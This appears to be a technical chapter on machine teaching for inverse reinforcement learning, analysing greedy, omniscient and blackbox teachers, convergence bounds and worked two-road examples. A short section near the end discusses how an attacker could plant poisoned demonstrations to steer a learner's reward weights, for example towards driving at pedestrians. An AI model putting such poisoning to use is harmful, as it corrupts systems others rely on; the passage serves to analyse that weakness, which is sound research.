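| Any input up to a fixed length (synthesis) | Order log(1/ε) examples |
| Weighted sums of inputs from a pool (combination) | The same rate, if such sums can produce the direction from the starting weights to λ* |
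| Inputs from a pool, made longer or shorter (rescalable pool) | Order log(1/ε), but more examples if the pool covers directions poorly |
| Inputs from a pool, unchanged | No rate given |

Pool volume measures how well a pool covers the directions in which the weights might need to move. For each direction, the closest input in the pool is the one that makes the smallest angle with it, given that the teacher can reverse and rescale inputs. The pool volume is the cosine of that angle for the worst-covered direction. It equals 1 if the pool contains every direction and is lower for any finite pool with more than one dimension to cover.

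If the pool volume is κ, the proof guarantees at best that each example multiplies the squared distance by 1 − κ². With κ = 0.9, six examples are enough to reduce the distance to a hundredth of its starting value. With κ = 0.5, where the nearest input can be 60 degrees off, the same reduction can take 33 examples.

Most of their experiments use an unchanged pool, which the theorems on speed do not cover. The greedy teacher still beat random selection on simulated data, handwritten digits and the final layer of an image classifier. On the simulated data, it also beat a teacher that drew at random from the examples the greedy teacher had selected, so the improvement must also come partly from the order of the examples and how often each is repeated. On video of an infant playing with toys, the greedy teacher chose long runs of the same object, similar to the infant's own viewing pattern.

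The results for logistic loss have two limits that matter for IRL. The proof requires target weights of length 1 or less, while (2.2, 2.2) has length 3.1. A two-road learner with weights that short could act correctly at most 73% of the time on either road. The proof also allows the teacher to choose any labels, including ones that differ from the target model's. Such a teacher can mislabel an example to shrink learner weights that have grown too large, but a teacher that demonstrates only its own optimal behaviour cannot.

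### From examples to demonstrations

To use the greedy rule in IRL, Kamalaruban and colleagues first replace the target policy with the target weights λ*. They then replace the gradient g with that of the sequential MCE-IRL learner. In each round, the teacher chooses the starting state s and trajectory ξ that minimise

η² ‖μ(πₜ, s) − μ(ξ)‖² − 2η (λₜ − λ*) · ( μ(πₜ, s) − μ(ξ) )

The teacher evaluates this in three steps:

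1. For each possible starting state, it calculates the learner's feature expectation under its current policy.
2. It works out the feature totals of the trajectories that its own policy can produce from that state.
3. It scores every pair of starting state and trajectory, and shows the learner the one with the lowest score.

A demonstration is now difficult if its features differ greatly from those the learner would collect. It is useful if this difference would move the weights towards λ*. The formula leaves out the projection that limits the length of the weights, but this is harmless because projection can never take the weights further from λ* as long as λ* is within the limit.

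The ideal demonstration would have the feature total

μ(πₜ, s) − (λₜ − λ*) / η

and would take the learner to λ* immediately. For the two-road learner at (0, 1), the ideal total on road A is (2.7, 1.2). The actual demonstration has a total of (1, 0). Road A is only one step long and has no pedestrian, so no behaviour there could produce the ideal total.

An IRL teacher can show only rollouts, the trajectories that its own policy produces. It can't combine two trajectories or strengthen one, so it is closest to the teacher with an unchanged pool. To prove convergence despite this limit, Kamalaruban and colleagues assume richness, meaning that some available demonstration always moves the learner almost straight towards λ*.

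When chance can produce different trajectories from the same start, the teacher may have to run its policy many times to get the one it wants, and that trajectory may be unusual. For example, a car might skid into the clear lane by luck, and the teacher might show this because it happens to move the learner's weights closer to the right ones. Demonstrations chosen this way no longer average out to the teacher's normal behaviour. The learner reaches the right weights only because the teacher checks how each demonstration changes the learner's weights.

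### Choosing the target weights

The true reward weights can be a poor choice for λ*. In the two-road example, the true weights are (1, 1) because the right action earns a reward of 1 on either road. A learner with those weights acts correctly only 73% of the time, which leaves a gap of 0.27 in average reward.

For linear rewards, Kamalaruban and colleagues instead use the weights that make the teacher's own demonstrations most likely. They cite Ziebart's result that the soft policy for these weights has the same feature expectation as the demonstrations, so if the demonstrations are representative, this policy earns almost the same reward as the teacher. The teacher fits the weights privately, before the first round, so these demonstrations don't count towards the teaching effort.

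They also calculate how many demonstrations the fitting needs. With d features, true reward weights w and an allowed failure probability δ, the number is at least

(2d / a²) log(2d / δ), where a = (1 − γ) ε / (2‖w‖)

For eight features, reward weights of length 10, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 and a 10% chance of failure, this comes to about 3.2 million demonstrations. A simulator might produce that many easily, but the teacher could also avoid sampling, because it knows the whole MDP and its own policy and can calculate its feature expectation directly.

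A more serious problem is that the most likely weights may not exist. On the two roads, the teacher never makes a mistake, and the likelihood of a correct action on each road is σ(λ₁) σ(λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two weights. This likelihood is 0.81 at (2.2, 2.2) and 0.99 at (5, 5). It approaches 1 as the weights grow but never reaches it, so no finite weights maximise it. A soft policy always gives the wrong action some probability, so it can't exactly match a teacher who never takes that action.

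The teacher therefore has to choose a finite λ*. It could take the most likely weights whose length is within the learner's bound z, but z is meant to be large, so the target could be unnecessarily far away. It is better to choose λ* based on the required performance. To act correctly with probability p on a road, the learner needs a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%.

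The second target is only about twice as far from zero, but takes much longer to reach because the learner's steps shrink as its behaviour improves. From (0, 1), the teacher needs 17 demonstrations to bring the gap below 0.1 and about 200 to bring it below 0.01.

Many weights can meet the same performance goal, and some are closer to the learner's starting weights than others. The fitting method uses only the teacher's demonstrations, not the learner's starting weights, so it may pick a target that takes more rounds to reach than necessary.

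### Greedy sequences compared with the fastest ones

A greedy teacher looks only one step ahead. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their teachers may not be optimal, and note that checking every sequence of examples is impossible. With 10 examples and 20 rounds, there are 10²⁰ sequences.

*An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) presents a way to search for the shortest teaching sequence in a simple case. It treats teaching as a time-optimal control problem, like finding the quickest way to steer a vehicle from one position to another. The learner fits a linear model by gradient descent on squared error with a learning rate of 0.01. The teacher can invent any input of length up to 1 and any label between −1 and 1. A numerical solver searches for a sequence with a given number of examples that brings the learner exactly to the target, and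 a binary search finds the smallest number that works. The results for a target of (1, 0) were as follows.

| Starting weights | Examples, greedy teacher | Examples, shortest sequence found |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 219 | 151 |
| (0, 2.5) | 241 | 153 |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | 310 | 259 |

In another set of tasks, Lessard and colleagues made both the starting and target weights up to eight times larger. The shortest sequence grew from 148 examples to 346, while the greedy one grew from 233 to 10,581. A simple teacher that always moved the weights in a straight line towards the target needed only 2,849 examples in the largest task.

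The greedy teacher did badly because its first steps moved the weights quickly towards the target but into a region where further progress was slow. If the weights are at (r, 0), with r at least one half, no example can move them outward along that axis by more than η/(4r). With a learning rate η of 0.01, this limit is 0.0025 when r = 1 and about 0.0003 when r = 8. The shortest sequences avoid the slow region by taking a less direct route.

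The control results show that monotonicity fails in these tasks. If it held, no sequence of examples could bring the learner closer to the target than the greedy one in the same number of rounds. Liu and colleagues use their monotonicity theorem to compare greedy teaching with random teaching, but their proof does not require the other teacher to be random. Monotonicity probably fails here because labels are limited, a restriction Liu and colleagues do not impose in regression. When labels are limited, the learner's next step depends on where its weights are as well as on how far they are from the target.

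Long sequences are hard to plan in full because the solver must handle every step at once. Lessard and colleagues point out that when the teacher follows a fixed list, small numerical errors build up and the learner drifts from the planned path. They suggest computing the best path first and then choosing each example to keep the learner close to it. Mignacco and Mori make a similar distinction for neural networks, where a training schedule that makes the most progress at each step can be much better than a constant one but does not guarantee the best final result.

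An IRL teacher may also be unable to undo a greedy choice. For example, suppose the learner with roads A, B and C, where road C has both grass and a pedestrian, starts at (0, 0) with a target of (2, 0.4). A demonstration on road C would move it to (0.5, 0.5), which is 1.50 from the target, while one on road A would leave it 1.55 away. The greedy teacher therefore chooses road C. This raises the second weight above its target of 0.4, and no demonstration can lower it, so the distance can never fall below 0.1.

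A teacher that plans ahead can show road A first. The learner then takes a smaller step on road C and reaches (0.88, 0.38). Six more demonstrations on road A bring it to (2.05, 0.38), which is 0.05 from the target. The greedy teacher's overshoot does no harm on these roads, where a larger weight only makes the learner avoid pedestrians more reliably. It could matter on a road where the car has to choose between two hazards, because the relative size of the weights determines which one the learner avoids.

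## What the convergence guarantee proves and what it assumes

An overshoot like the one on road C would do no lasting harm if a later demonstration could correct it. The convergence proof by Kamalaruban and colleagues makes a similar assumption, that a suitable demonstration is available in every round. Under this assumption, their omniscient teacher needs only on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to bring the learner's expected reward within ε of the teacher's.

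Let ν(λ) be the expected discounted reward, under the true reward function, of the soft policy with weights λ, and let ν_T be the teacher's. The gap between them splits into two parts:

|ν_T − ν(λ)| ≤ |ν_T − ν(λ*)| + |ν(λ*) − ν(λ)|

The proof splits the learner's loss into two parts and allows ε/2 for each. The first is the loss that would remain if the learner had exactly the target weights λ*, and no demonstration can change it. The second is the loss from not having reached those weights yet. The proof therefore has to show that the learner's weights approach λ*, that nearby weights give similar expected reward, and that the learner can represent a good enough policy.

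### Getting the weights close to the target

The richness assumption requires that in every round the teacher has a demonstration ξₜ whose feature total satisfies

μ(ξₜ) = μ(πₜ, s₀) − c (λₜ − λ*) + δ

The number c lies between 0 and 1/ηₜ and can change from round to round. The vector δ can point in any direction but has length at most Δ. When the learner updates on this demonstration, the term with c moves its weights straight towards λ* by a fraction ηₜc of the remaining distance, and δ adds an error to that step. A small Δ therefore means a rich supply of demonstrations.

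Let β be the smallest value of ηₜc over all rounds, so that every demonstration removes at least a share β of the distance, apart from the deviation. Lemma 1 of the paper states that the learner gets within ε′ of the target weights if the deviation is no larger than

Δ = β² ε′² / ( 4η [ 4(1 − β) z + 1 ] )

where η is the largest learning rate and z is the bound on the length of the weights. The number of demonstrations this takes is

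log( 2‖λ₁ − λ*‖ / ε′ ) / log( 1 / (1 − β) )

Because the first formula contains ε′², halving the distance to be reached cuts the permitted deviation to a quarter. The square comes from the method of proof, in which Kamalaruban and colleagues track the squared distance to the target, replace the remaining distance in one term with its largest possible value, 2z, and then split a square root into two.

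A shorter argument, which is not in their paper, avoids this loss. Putting the richness condition into the update rule, and leaving out the projection for the moment, gives

λₜ₊₁ − λ* = (1 − ηₜc)(λₜ − λ*) + ηₜδ

By the triangle inequality, the new distance is at most (1 − β) times the old one plus ηΔ. The projection can only reduce it further. After n demonstrations the distance is therefore at most

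(1 − β)ⁿ ‖λ₁ − λ*‖ + ηΔ / β

The first term dies away, so the learner ends up in a ball of radius ηΔ/β around the target. To get within ε′, it is enough to make each term ε′/2, which allows a deviation of

Δ = β ε′ / (2η)

The permitted deviation is proportional to ε′ rather than its square, and the number of demonstrations stays the same. With η = 1, β = 0.1, z = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, the permitted deviation is 0.0005, compared with 0.0000000068 in Lemma 1.

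### From close weights to close reward

Lemma 2 converts a distance between weights into a difference in expected reward. For any two weight vectors λ and λ′,

|ν(λ) − ν(λ′)| ≤ R_max √( 8m ‖λ − λ′‖ / (1 − γ)⁵ )

R_max is the largest absolute reward for a single step. Moving the weights of the learner's reward function by a distance r changes the reward of any state-action pair by at most mr, where m is a constant. For a linear reward with d features between 0 and 1, m is √d.

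The proof follows a change in the weights through to its effect on reward:

1. A move of length r changes every reward by at most mr.
2. It changes each soft long-run value Q by at most M = mr / (1 − γ), because the change in reward can recur at every later step.
3. In any state, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is then at most M.
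4. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences in the action probabilities add up to at most √(2M).
5. Different actions lead to different states, so the occupancy measures can differ by up to 2 / (1 − γ) times as much.
6. Multiplying by R_max / (1 − γ) gives the difference in expected reward.

The square root in step 4 makes the bound very loose when the weights are close. On the two roads, where γ is 0 and m is 1, moving the weights from (2.2, 2.2) to (2.1, 2.1) lowers the average reward by 0.009. The lemma's bound on this difference is 1.06, which is more than the learner could lose by always choosing the wrong action.

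Most of this looseness is avoidable too. Kamalaruban and colleagues first show that the divergence in step 3 is at most M times D, where D is the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. They then drop the factor D. If they had kept it, Pinsker's inequality would give D² ≤ 2MD, and hence D ≤ 2M, with no square root. The lemma would become

|ν(λ) − ν(λ′)| ≤ 4m R_max ‖λ − λ′‖ / (1 − γ)³

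For the same move on the two roads, this bounds the difference at 0.57. That is still about 60 times the actual difference, but the bound now shrinks in proportion to the distance.

The converse of each version is false, because a learner can behave well with weights far from λ*. Weights of (5, 5) are 4.0 away from (2.2, 2.2) and give a better policy on both roads. With some non-linear rewards, two distant weight vectors can define the same reward function. For instance, if part of the reward is the square of a weighted sum, reversing the sign of every weight in that sum leaves the reward unchanged. Yengera and colleagues warn that with non-linear rewards, forcing the learner towards one fixed set of weights does not necessarily work well.

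### A target the learner can represent

Kamalaruban and colleagues call a learner ℓ-learnable if its reward model has some weights of length at most z that give a soft policy whose expected reward is within ℓ of the teacher's. The theorem's remaining premise is that the learner is ε/2-learnable and that the teacher knows weights that achieve this.

For linear rewards, the paper takes them to be the weights that make the teacher's behaviour most likely, which need not exist when the teacher never makes a mistake. The theorem can do without them. Suppose the true reward is linear in the learner's features, with weights w, and take λ* = kw for a large number k. The soft policy for kw maximises k times the true expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, and with A possible actions this bonus is worth at most log A / (1 − γ) in total. The soft policy can therefore fall short of the optimal reward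 by no more than

log A / ( k (1 − γ) )

Setting k = 2 log A / ( ε (1 − γ) ) reduces the shortfall to ε/2. Suitable weights therefore exist in the linear case, provided z is large enough to include them. They may be very long, as k is about 220 with three actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. Shorter weights often work. On the two roads, for example, the formula gives a multiplier of 6.9 for a shortfall of 0.1, but 2.2 would do.

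No such argument works if the learner's features cannot express the true reward. The learner then cannot reduce the gap below some minimum, and the theorem does not apply to any ε less than twice that minimum.

### The guarantee in numbers

The theorem combines the two lemmas by choosing the weight distance at which Lemma 2 gives a reward difference of ε/2:

ε′ = (1 − γ)⁵ ε² / ( 32m R_max² )

Because the logarithm of 1/ε′ is twice the logarithm of 1/ε plus a constant, the number of demonstrations is of order log(1/ε).

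Suppose γ = 0.99, the largest reward is 10, there are eight features, and the learner must come within ε = 1 of the teacher. This goal is strict but not unreasonable, since a policy could earn up to 1,000 in total. The formula gives an ε′ of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the learner starts at a distance of 10 from the target weights, it has to cover all but about one part in 10¹⁵ of that distance.

The logarithm still keeps the number of demonstrations modest, at about 35/β, but the richness requirement is extreme. The following table uses η = 1, β = 0.1 and z = 10.

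| Version of the bounds | Required weight distance | Permitted deviation | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lemmas as published | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 8.2 × 10⁻³³ | 334 |
| Shorter argument for the weights, published Lemma 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 334 |
| Shorter argument for the weights, Lemma 2 without the square root | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 212 |

The feature totals in the paper are weighted averages, so they lie between 0 and 1 when the features do. Standard 64-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish two numbers near 1 that differ by less than about 10⁻¹⁶, so a program using it could not check whether a demonstration met the published condition.

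The tighter bounds relax the condition by more than 22 orders of magnitude without changing the teacher or the learner, so much of its strictness comes from the proof. But a deviation of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ is still far smaller than a teacher could expect to achieve with a limited set of starting states. For fixed β, the permitted deviation also goes to zero as ε does, while the demonstrations available to the teacher stay the same. Dividing ε by 10 divides the permitted deviation by 10,000 in the published theorem and by 10 in the tightest version.

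### Whether demonstrations can be rich enough

A teacher with a fixed pool of demonstrations has a fixed richness. In this case, the shorter argument shows that the learner approaches the target quickly until it is within a distance of ηΔ/β, but it does not guarantee further progress. Lowering the learning rate η does not reduce this distance, because β = ηc for a constant c, which makes the distance Δ/c.

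On the two roads, this radius is large. When the learner's weights are (0, 1), the target is (2.2, 2.2) and the learning rate is 1, a demonstration on road A moves the weights by (0.5, 0), which is 29 degrees off the direction of the target. This step covers 17.5% of the distance and has a deviation of 0.24. Under the theory, if later demonstrations were equally good, the learner would get within 1.4 of the target, having started 2.5 away.

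The condition becomes harder to meet close to the target, because the term c(λₜ − λ*) is small there and δ has to account for almost the whole difference between the demonstration and the learner's own average. The teacher would need a demonstration whose feature total nearly equals that average. But the average comes from a soft policy that sometimes acts badly, and the demonstration is a single trajectory from a teacher that never does. In the two-road example, a learner with the target weights should stop learning, but it still acts wrongly 10% of the time, so either demonstration has a deviation of 0.10.

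Once the learner has gone past the target, richness fails. At (2.3, 2.3) both weights are too high, and every demonstration raises one of them. The only admissible choice is c = 0, which makes β zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A demonstration on road A takes the learner to (2.39, 2.3), and the distance to the target grows from 0.14 to 0.22. The policy still improves, with the gap in average reward falling from 0.091 to 0.087, so richness is sufficient for good teaching but not necessary.

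Larger tasks can offer richer demonstrations because long trajectories pass through many combinations of features. Some of these involve trade-offs, such as driving over grass to avoid a pedestrian, where one weight rises relative to another. Chance also helps when it gives the teacher several trajectories to choose from. If the teacher followed a soft policy, it would occasionally take the wrong action on the two roads, and showing the learner such a mistake would lower a weight that had grown too large. Yengera and colleagues assume a soft policy for their difficulty-ratio teacher, whose guarantee is also of order log(1/ε) and depends on richness. Kamalaruban and colleagues use an optimal teacher policy in their experiments and do not measure how rich its demonstrations are.

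### What the logarithm hides

The expression "order log(1/ε)" leaves out constants, and in this theorem they can matter more than the logarithm. One limit applies to every teacher, however much it knows. Let L be the greatest length that a feature expectation can have. A single update then moves the weights by at most 2ηL, so to get within ε′ of the target the learner needs at least

( ‖λ₁ − λ*‖ − ε′ ) / ( 2ηL )

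demonstrations. For eight features between 0 and 1, L is at most 2.83. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting distance of 10, no teacher can finish in fewer than 18 demonstrations. The minimum grows in direct proportion to the starting distance, although the formula in Lemma 1 seems to depend only on its logarithm.

The two are consistent because β also depends on the starting distance. To remove a share β of a distance of 10, the first demonstration has to move the weights by about 10β. It can move them by at most 0.57, so β is at most about 0.057 in this example. With the ε′ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ from above, the theorem's count is then at least 600.

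More seriously, β can depend on ε. On the two roads, the learner acts wrongly with probability ε/2 at the target weights that leave a gap of ε/2. When one weight is still 1 short of its target, the learner's shortfall on that road is only about 1.4ε, so a demonstration with a learning rate of 1 removes at most a fraction of about 1.4ε of the distance. As ε shrinks, β shrinks in proportion, and the factor 1/β in the number of demonstrations grows like 1/ε.

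The two-road learner slows down in this way. It needs 17 demonstrations to reach a gap of 0.1, about 200 for 0.01, and about 2,000 for 0.001. Each tenfold reduction in the gap multiplies the number of demonstrations by about ten, whereas growth like log(1/ε) would add the same number each time.

These roads don't contradict the theorem, because its premises fail on them. But the roads have no unusual features. Teaching slows down in the same way wherever the learner follows a soft policy, the teacher always acts correctly, the learner's steps shrink as it improves, and every demonstration pushes the weights in a direction the learner already favours.

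### The comparison with random demonstrations

Kamalaruban and colleagues write that their result can mean a drastic speed-up over a random teacher. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the number of demonstrations the omniscient teacher needs. To establish the speed-up, they would also need a lower bound showing that a random teacher needs many more demonstrations on the same task, and the paper doesn't give one. It refers instead to the exponential improvement that Liu and colleagues reported for regression and classification.

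In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) call a learning problem exponentially teachable if the total number of examples and test questions is at most a polynomial in log(1/ε). They contrast this with order 1/ε², the usual rate for gradient descent on random examples. For ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is about 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000, before any constants.

However, the rate of 1/ε² is an upper bound for noisy examples, and random teaching can be much faster without noise. For example, a regression learner might have d weights and receive examples that each involve just one weight and have exactly the label the target weights would give. Each example then multiplies the error in that weight by 1 − η. A random teacher picks each weight about once every d examples, so the error still falls exponentially. A careful teacher could save a constant factor by concentrating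 on the weights with the largest errors, but both teachers need on the order of log(1/ε) examples. When comparing the two teachers, Liu and colleagues prove only that the greedy teacher is never slower than the random one under teaching monotonicity.

The two-road learner shows the same thing for IRL, at a slower rate. A random teacher that picks each road half the time splits its demonstrations about equally, which is close to the best split, so it also needs about 200 demonstrations to bring the gap below 0.01. If there were also 18 roads on which the learner already acted almost perfectly, the random teacher would waste nine out of ten demonstrations and need about 2,000. The careful teacher would need far fewer, but the difference is a constant factor that depends on the task, not an exponential gap.

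*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) does prove a lower bound for random demonstrations in a related setting. The expert follows a soft policy with unknown weights for a fixed number of steps, and the learner may use any method to estimate those weights from n independent trajectories. Even if the weights are known to lie in a particular neighbourhood, however small, it contains weights for which the squared error is at least of order d/n with probability at least one half, once n is large enough. The error measure gives more importance to directions in weight space that affect behaviour more. Reaching an error of ε′ therefore takes on the order of d/ε′² random trajectories.

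That bound applies only to independently drawn trajectories, so it does not restrict a teacher that selects its demonstrations. For a soft expert with a sufficiently rich supply, it would support an exponential gap between the number of selected and random demonstrations needed to reach given weights. But the bound depends on randomness in the expert's actions. A soft expert sometimes acts badly by chance, and the learner needs many trajectories to estimate how often. The teacher in the 2019 theorem always acts optimally, so on roads where every action has a deterministic outcome, its demonstrations contain no noise to average out.

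The lower bound also concerns the weights, not the reward. A random teacher could leave the learner with inaccurate weights but a good policy, because the converse of Lemma 2 does not hold. Teaching is meant to achieve a small gap in expected reward, and for that goal the exponential advantage over random demonstrations remains a conjecture carried over from other kinds of learning.

### Fast teaching and poisoned demonstrations

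Kamalaruban and colleagues end their paper by noting a weakness that follows from their result. If a teacher can steer a learner quickly, so can an attacker who plants demonstrations in its training data. They conclude that the sequential MCE-IRL learner is brittle against such poisoning and leave a robust version to future work.

The structure of the proof supports the concern, because only the learnability premise concerns whether λ* is good. The argument that the weights converge holds for any target within the learner's bound, including one that makes a car drive towards pedestrians. An attacker may also have more demonstrations to choose from than an honest teacher, since it does not have to follow the optimal policy and can include any behaviour that moves the weights towards its target.

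Like the omniscient teacher, however, this attacker would have to know the learner's weights and update rule, and would face the same limits on speed. Each planted demonstration moves the weights by at most 2ηL, so a small learning rate gives the learner's owner more time to notice the change, though it also slows learning from an honest teacher. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) has since given upper and lower bounds on how many planted comparisons an attacker needs to impose a chosen policy on systems that learn from human preferences.

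## The blackbox teacher

Most teachers, such as a driving instructor or a program that teaches a person on a simulator, cannot read a learner's weights. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) list three things that researchers usually assume a teacher knows: the target, the learner's representation of the task, and the parameters that govern how the learner learns. Blackbox teachers lack some of this knowledge and test the learner to compensate.

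Researchers disagree about what must be hidden from the teacher for a learner to count as a black box. For Liu and colleagues, it is the learner's features and weights. The blackbox teacher of Kamalaruban and colleagues also has no access to the learner's update rule, but it has access to the true reward. In *Black-box Generalization of Machine Teaching* (2022), the hidden part is the learner's hypothesis class, the set of rules it can learn.

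### Working from the learner's outputs

In *Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu and colleagues proposed two teachers for regression and classification that see only the learner's outputs. The omniscient rule needs the learner's weights to calculate an example's usefulness, (λₜ − λ*) · g. The surrogate teacher replaces this with a lower bound. For any convex loss function, meaning one that never curves downwards,

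(λₜ − λ*) · g ≥ loss(λₜ) − loss(λ*)

The right-hand side is the learner's loss on the example minus the loss under the target weights. The teacher can compute both from outputs alone.

For the two-road learner, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of acting correctly. Suppose its weights are (0, 1) and the target is (4, 4). A demonstration on road A has a usefulness of 2.00 and a bound of 0.67, and one on road B has a usefulness of 0.81 and a bound of 0.30. The bound is about a third of the usefulness on both roads, so the surrogate teacher still picks road A, as the omniscient teacher does. The surrogate teacher can choose badly when the bound is much looser for some examples than for others. Liu and colleagues suspect a loose bound is why their surrogate teacher did poorly with support vector machines, a type of classifier.

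Their imitation teacher builds its own copy of the learner. If v holds the copy's weights and x is the last example, the teacher asks for the learner's output on x and corrects the copy:

v ← v − η_v ( v · x − learner's output ) x

Here η_v is the copy's own learning rate. The teacher then applies the greedy rule to the copy. If the copy starts at (0, 0), the learner's output on road B is 1, and η_v is 0.5, the copy moves to (0, 0.5). Its weight for road A does not change, so the copy is accurate only for the kinds of example the teacher has recently asked about. Even so, this teacher sped up learning in all three linear models that Liu and colleagues tested. On handwritten digits, learning was almost as fast as with the omniscient teacher, although the blackbox teacher and the learner used different features.

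### Examining the learner

*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, the follow-up paper by Liu and colleagues, introduced an active teacher that gives the learner an exam. This teacher knows the loss function and the optimiser, but not the learner's features or weights. It describes an example by a vector x, while the learner describes it by Mx, where M is an invertible matrix that the teacher doesn't know. The learner's output is λ · (Mx), where λ is its weight vector, and this equals (Mᵀλ) · x. The teacher therefore only has to find v = Mᵀλ, the learner's weights expressed in the teacher's features.

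With d features, v contains d unknown numbers. If the learner reports its output directly, each answer gives one linear equation, and d linearly independent questions determine v exactly. The same is true if the learner reports any one-to-one function of the output, because the teacher can reverse the function. For example, the two-road learner might report that it acts correctly with probability 0.50 on road A and 0.73 on road B. The teacher takes the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), for each answer and recovers the weights (0, 1) from two questions.

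Some answers carry less information. If a learner reports its output when it is positive and zero otherwise, the teacher needs up to 2d questions, because it asks about both x and −x and one of the two answers reveals the output. Yes/no answers are harder to use because they give only the sign of the output. A learner with weights (1, 2) and one with weights (10, 20) would answer every such question identically. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the teacher already knows the length of v. The teacher can then approximate v with a number of questions that grows roughly as d² log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error.

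Whether one exam is enough depends on M. When the learner takes a gradient step, v moves in the direction MᵀMx. If M only rotates or reflects the features, MᵀM is the identity matrix, so the teacher can apply every later update to its own copy of v, and any initial error in that copy stays the same size or shrinks. But if the learner's values for one feature are twice the teacher's, the step along that feature is four times what the teacher would expect. The teacher must then examine the learner in every round, though it can reuse the questions.

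The teacher does not need to know the learning rate in advance. It can examine the learner before and after one demonstration and compare the actual step with the gradient. If the two-road learner moves from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1) after a demonstration on road A, where its shortfall was 0.50, its learning rate must be 1.

Liu and colleagues then ask when the active teacher can teach as fast as the omniscient teacher, if exam questions count as well as examples. The results below are for tasks that an omniscient teacher can teach exponentially fast.

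| Learner's answers | Teacher invents inputs | Teacher combines inputs from a pool | Teacher rescales inputs from a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, or zero when negative | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Yes/no, with the length of v known | Fast | Fast | Not established |

The missing result matters because an IRL teacher has even less freedom than one that rescales inputs from a pool. If the rescaling teacher can also ask only about inputs from its pool, yes/no answers may not locate v accurately enough, and Liu and colleagues leave this case as an open problem. In the other cases, less precise exams require fewer questions but can weaken the guarantee from order log(1/ε) teaching examples to order 1/ε².

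In experiments with exact answers, the active teacher matched the omniscient teacher after the exam. With yes/no answers on images of the digits 7 and 9, it was slightly ahead at first, then fell behind as its errors began to matter. Liu and colleagues left the exam rounds out of the yes/no comparisons, so the curves show how good the chosen examples were but don't show the total effort.

The exam does not apply directly to IRL. When the road is one step long, the log-odds of the two actions are linear in λ. In a longer task, the log-odds also depend on the soft values of later states, which are not linear in λ, so d answers no longer give d linear equations.

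### Choosing the largest reward gap

Kamalaruban and colleagues' blackbox teacher, BBOXTEACHER, looks for the starting state from which the learner currently loses the most reward, without estimating the weights. It has no access to the learner's features or update rule, so it could not predict the effect of a demonstration even if it were given λ.

Two numbers, B and k, set the testing schedule (this B has nothing to do with road B). The teacher works as follows:

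1. Every B rounds, it asks the learner to perform k test runs from each possible starting state.
2. From these runs, it estimates how often the learner visits each state and takes each action.
3. It compares the reward from this behaviour with the reward from each demonstration its own policy could give from the same start.
4. It shows the demonstration with the largest difference, and uses the same estimate in each round until the next tests.

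In symbols, the teacher chooses the starting state s and trajectory ξ that maximise

| Σ ( ρ̂(s′, a′) − ρ_ξ(s′, a′) ) R(s′, a′) |

where ρ̂ is the learner's estimated occupancy measure from s, ρ_ξ is that of the demonstration, and the sum covers all state-action pairs. The first part of the sum is just the learner's average discounted reward, up to a constant factor. The teacher could therefore score each test run and average the scores, which is why it needs no information about the learner's features.

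The rule is more closely related to the omniscient one than it looks. If the true reward is linear, R = w · φ, then adding up the rewards is the same as multiplying w by the feature totals. As Yengera and colleagues point out, the quantity to maximise becomes

| w · ( μ(πₜ, s) − μ(ξ) ) | = | w · g |

where g is the gradient of the linear MCE-IRL learner. The omniscient teacher projects this gradient on λₜ − λ*, the direction from the target to the learner's weights, and subtracts a penalty for difficulty. The blackbox teacher projects it on the true reward weights and has no penalty.

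The absolute value is risky when outcomes are uncertain. If the teacher's car skids into a pedestrian by bad luck, the demonstration's reward is far below the learner's average, and the rule may select it because the difference is large. In their experiments, Yengera and colleagues have the teacher choose a starting state and show all the demonstrations from it together, which averages out much of this luck.

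The four teachers need different information:

| Teacher | What it must know | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Loss function, learning rate, target model | Outputs on all candidate examples |
| Imitation | Loss function, learning rate, target model | Output on the last example |
| Active | Loss function, optimiser, target model | Answers to exam questions |
| BBOXTEACHER | True reward, its own policy | Test runs from every starting state |

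### A case where the two rules disagree

The two-road learner shows what changes when the teacher uses reward instead of distance. Suppose a mistake reduces the reward by 0.5 on road A and by 10 on road B, so the true reward weights are (0.5, 10). The learner has weights (0, 1) and a learning rate of 1, and the omniscient teacher's target is (4, 4). With the target weights, the learner would act correctly 98% of the time on each road.

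| | Road A | Road B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's chance of a mistake | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Squared distance to target after a demonstration (25 before) | 21.25 | 23.46 |
| Reward gap before a demonstration | 0.25 | 2.69 |
| Expected loss summed over both roads after a demonstration (2.94 before) | 2.88 | 2.44 |

The omniscient teacher shows road A because that moves the weights further towards the target. The blackbox teacher, assuming its tests are accurate, shows road B, where mistakes are rarer but each causes a much larger loss. Its choice reduces the expected loss by 0.50, compared with 0.06 for the omniscient teacher's choice.

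After ten rounds, the omniscient teacher has shown road A six times and road B four times, and its learner's loss is 1.45. The blackbox teacher has shown only road B, and its learner's loss is lower, at 1.03, even though that learner is further from (4, 4). The blackbox teacher keeps showing road B for 38 rounds, until the gap on road B falls below the 0.25 gap on road A. By then the omniscient teacher has almost caught up, with a loss of 0.51 compared with the blackbox teacher's 0.50.

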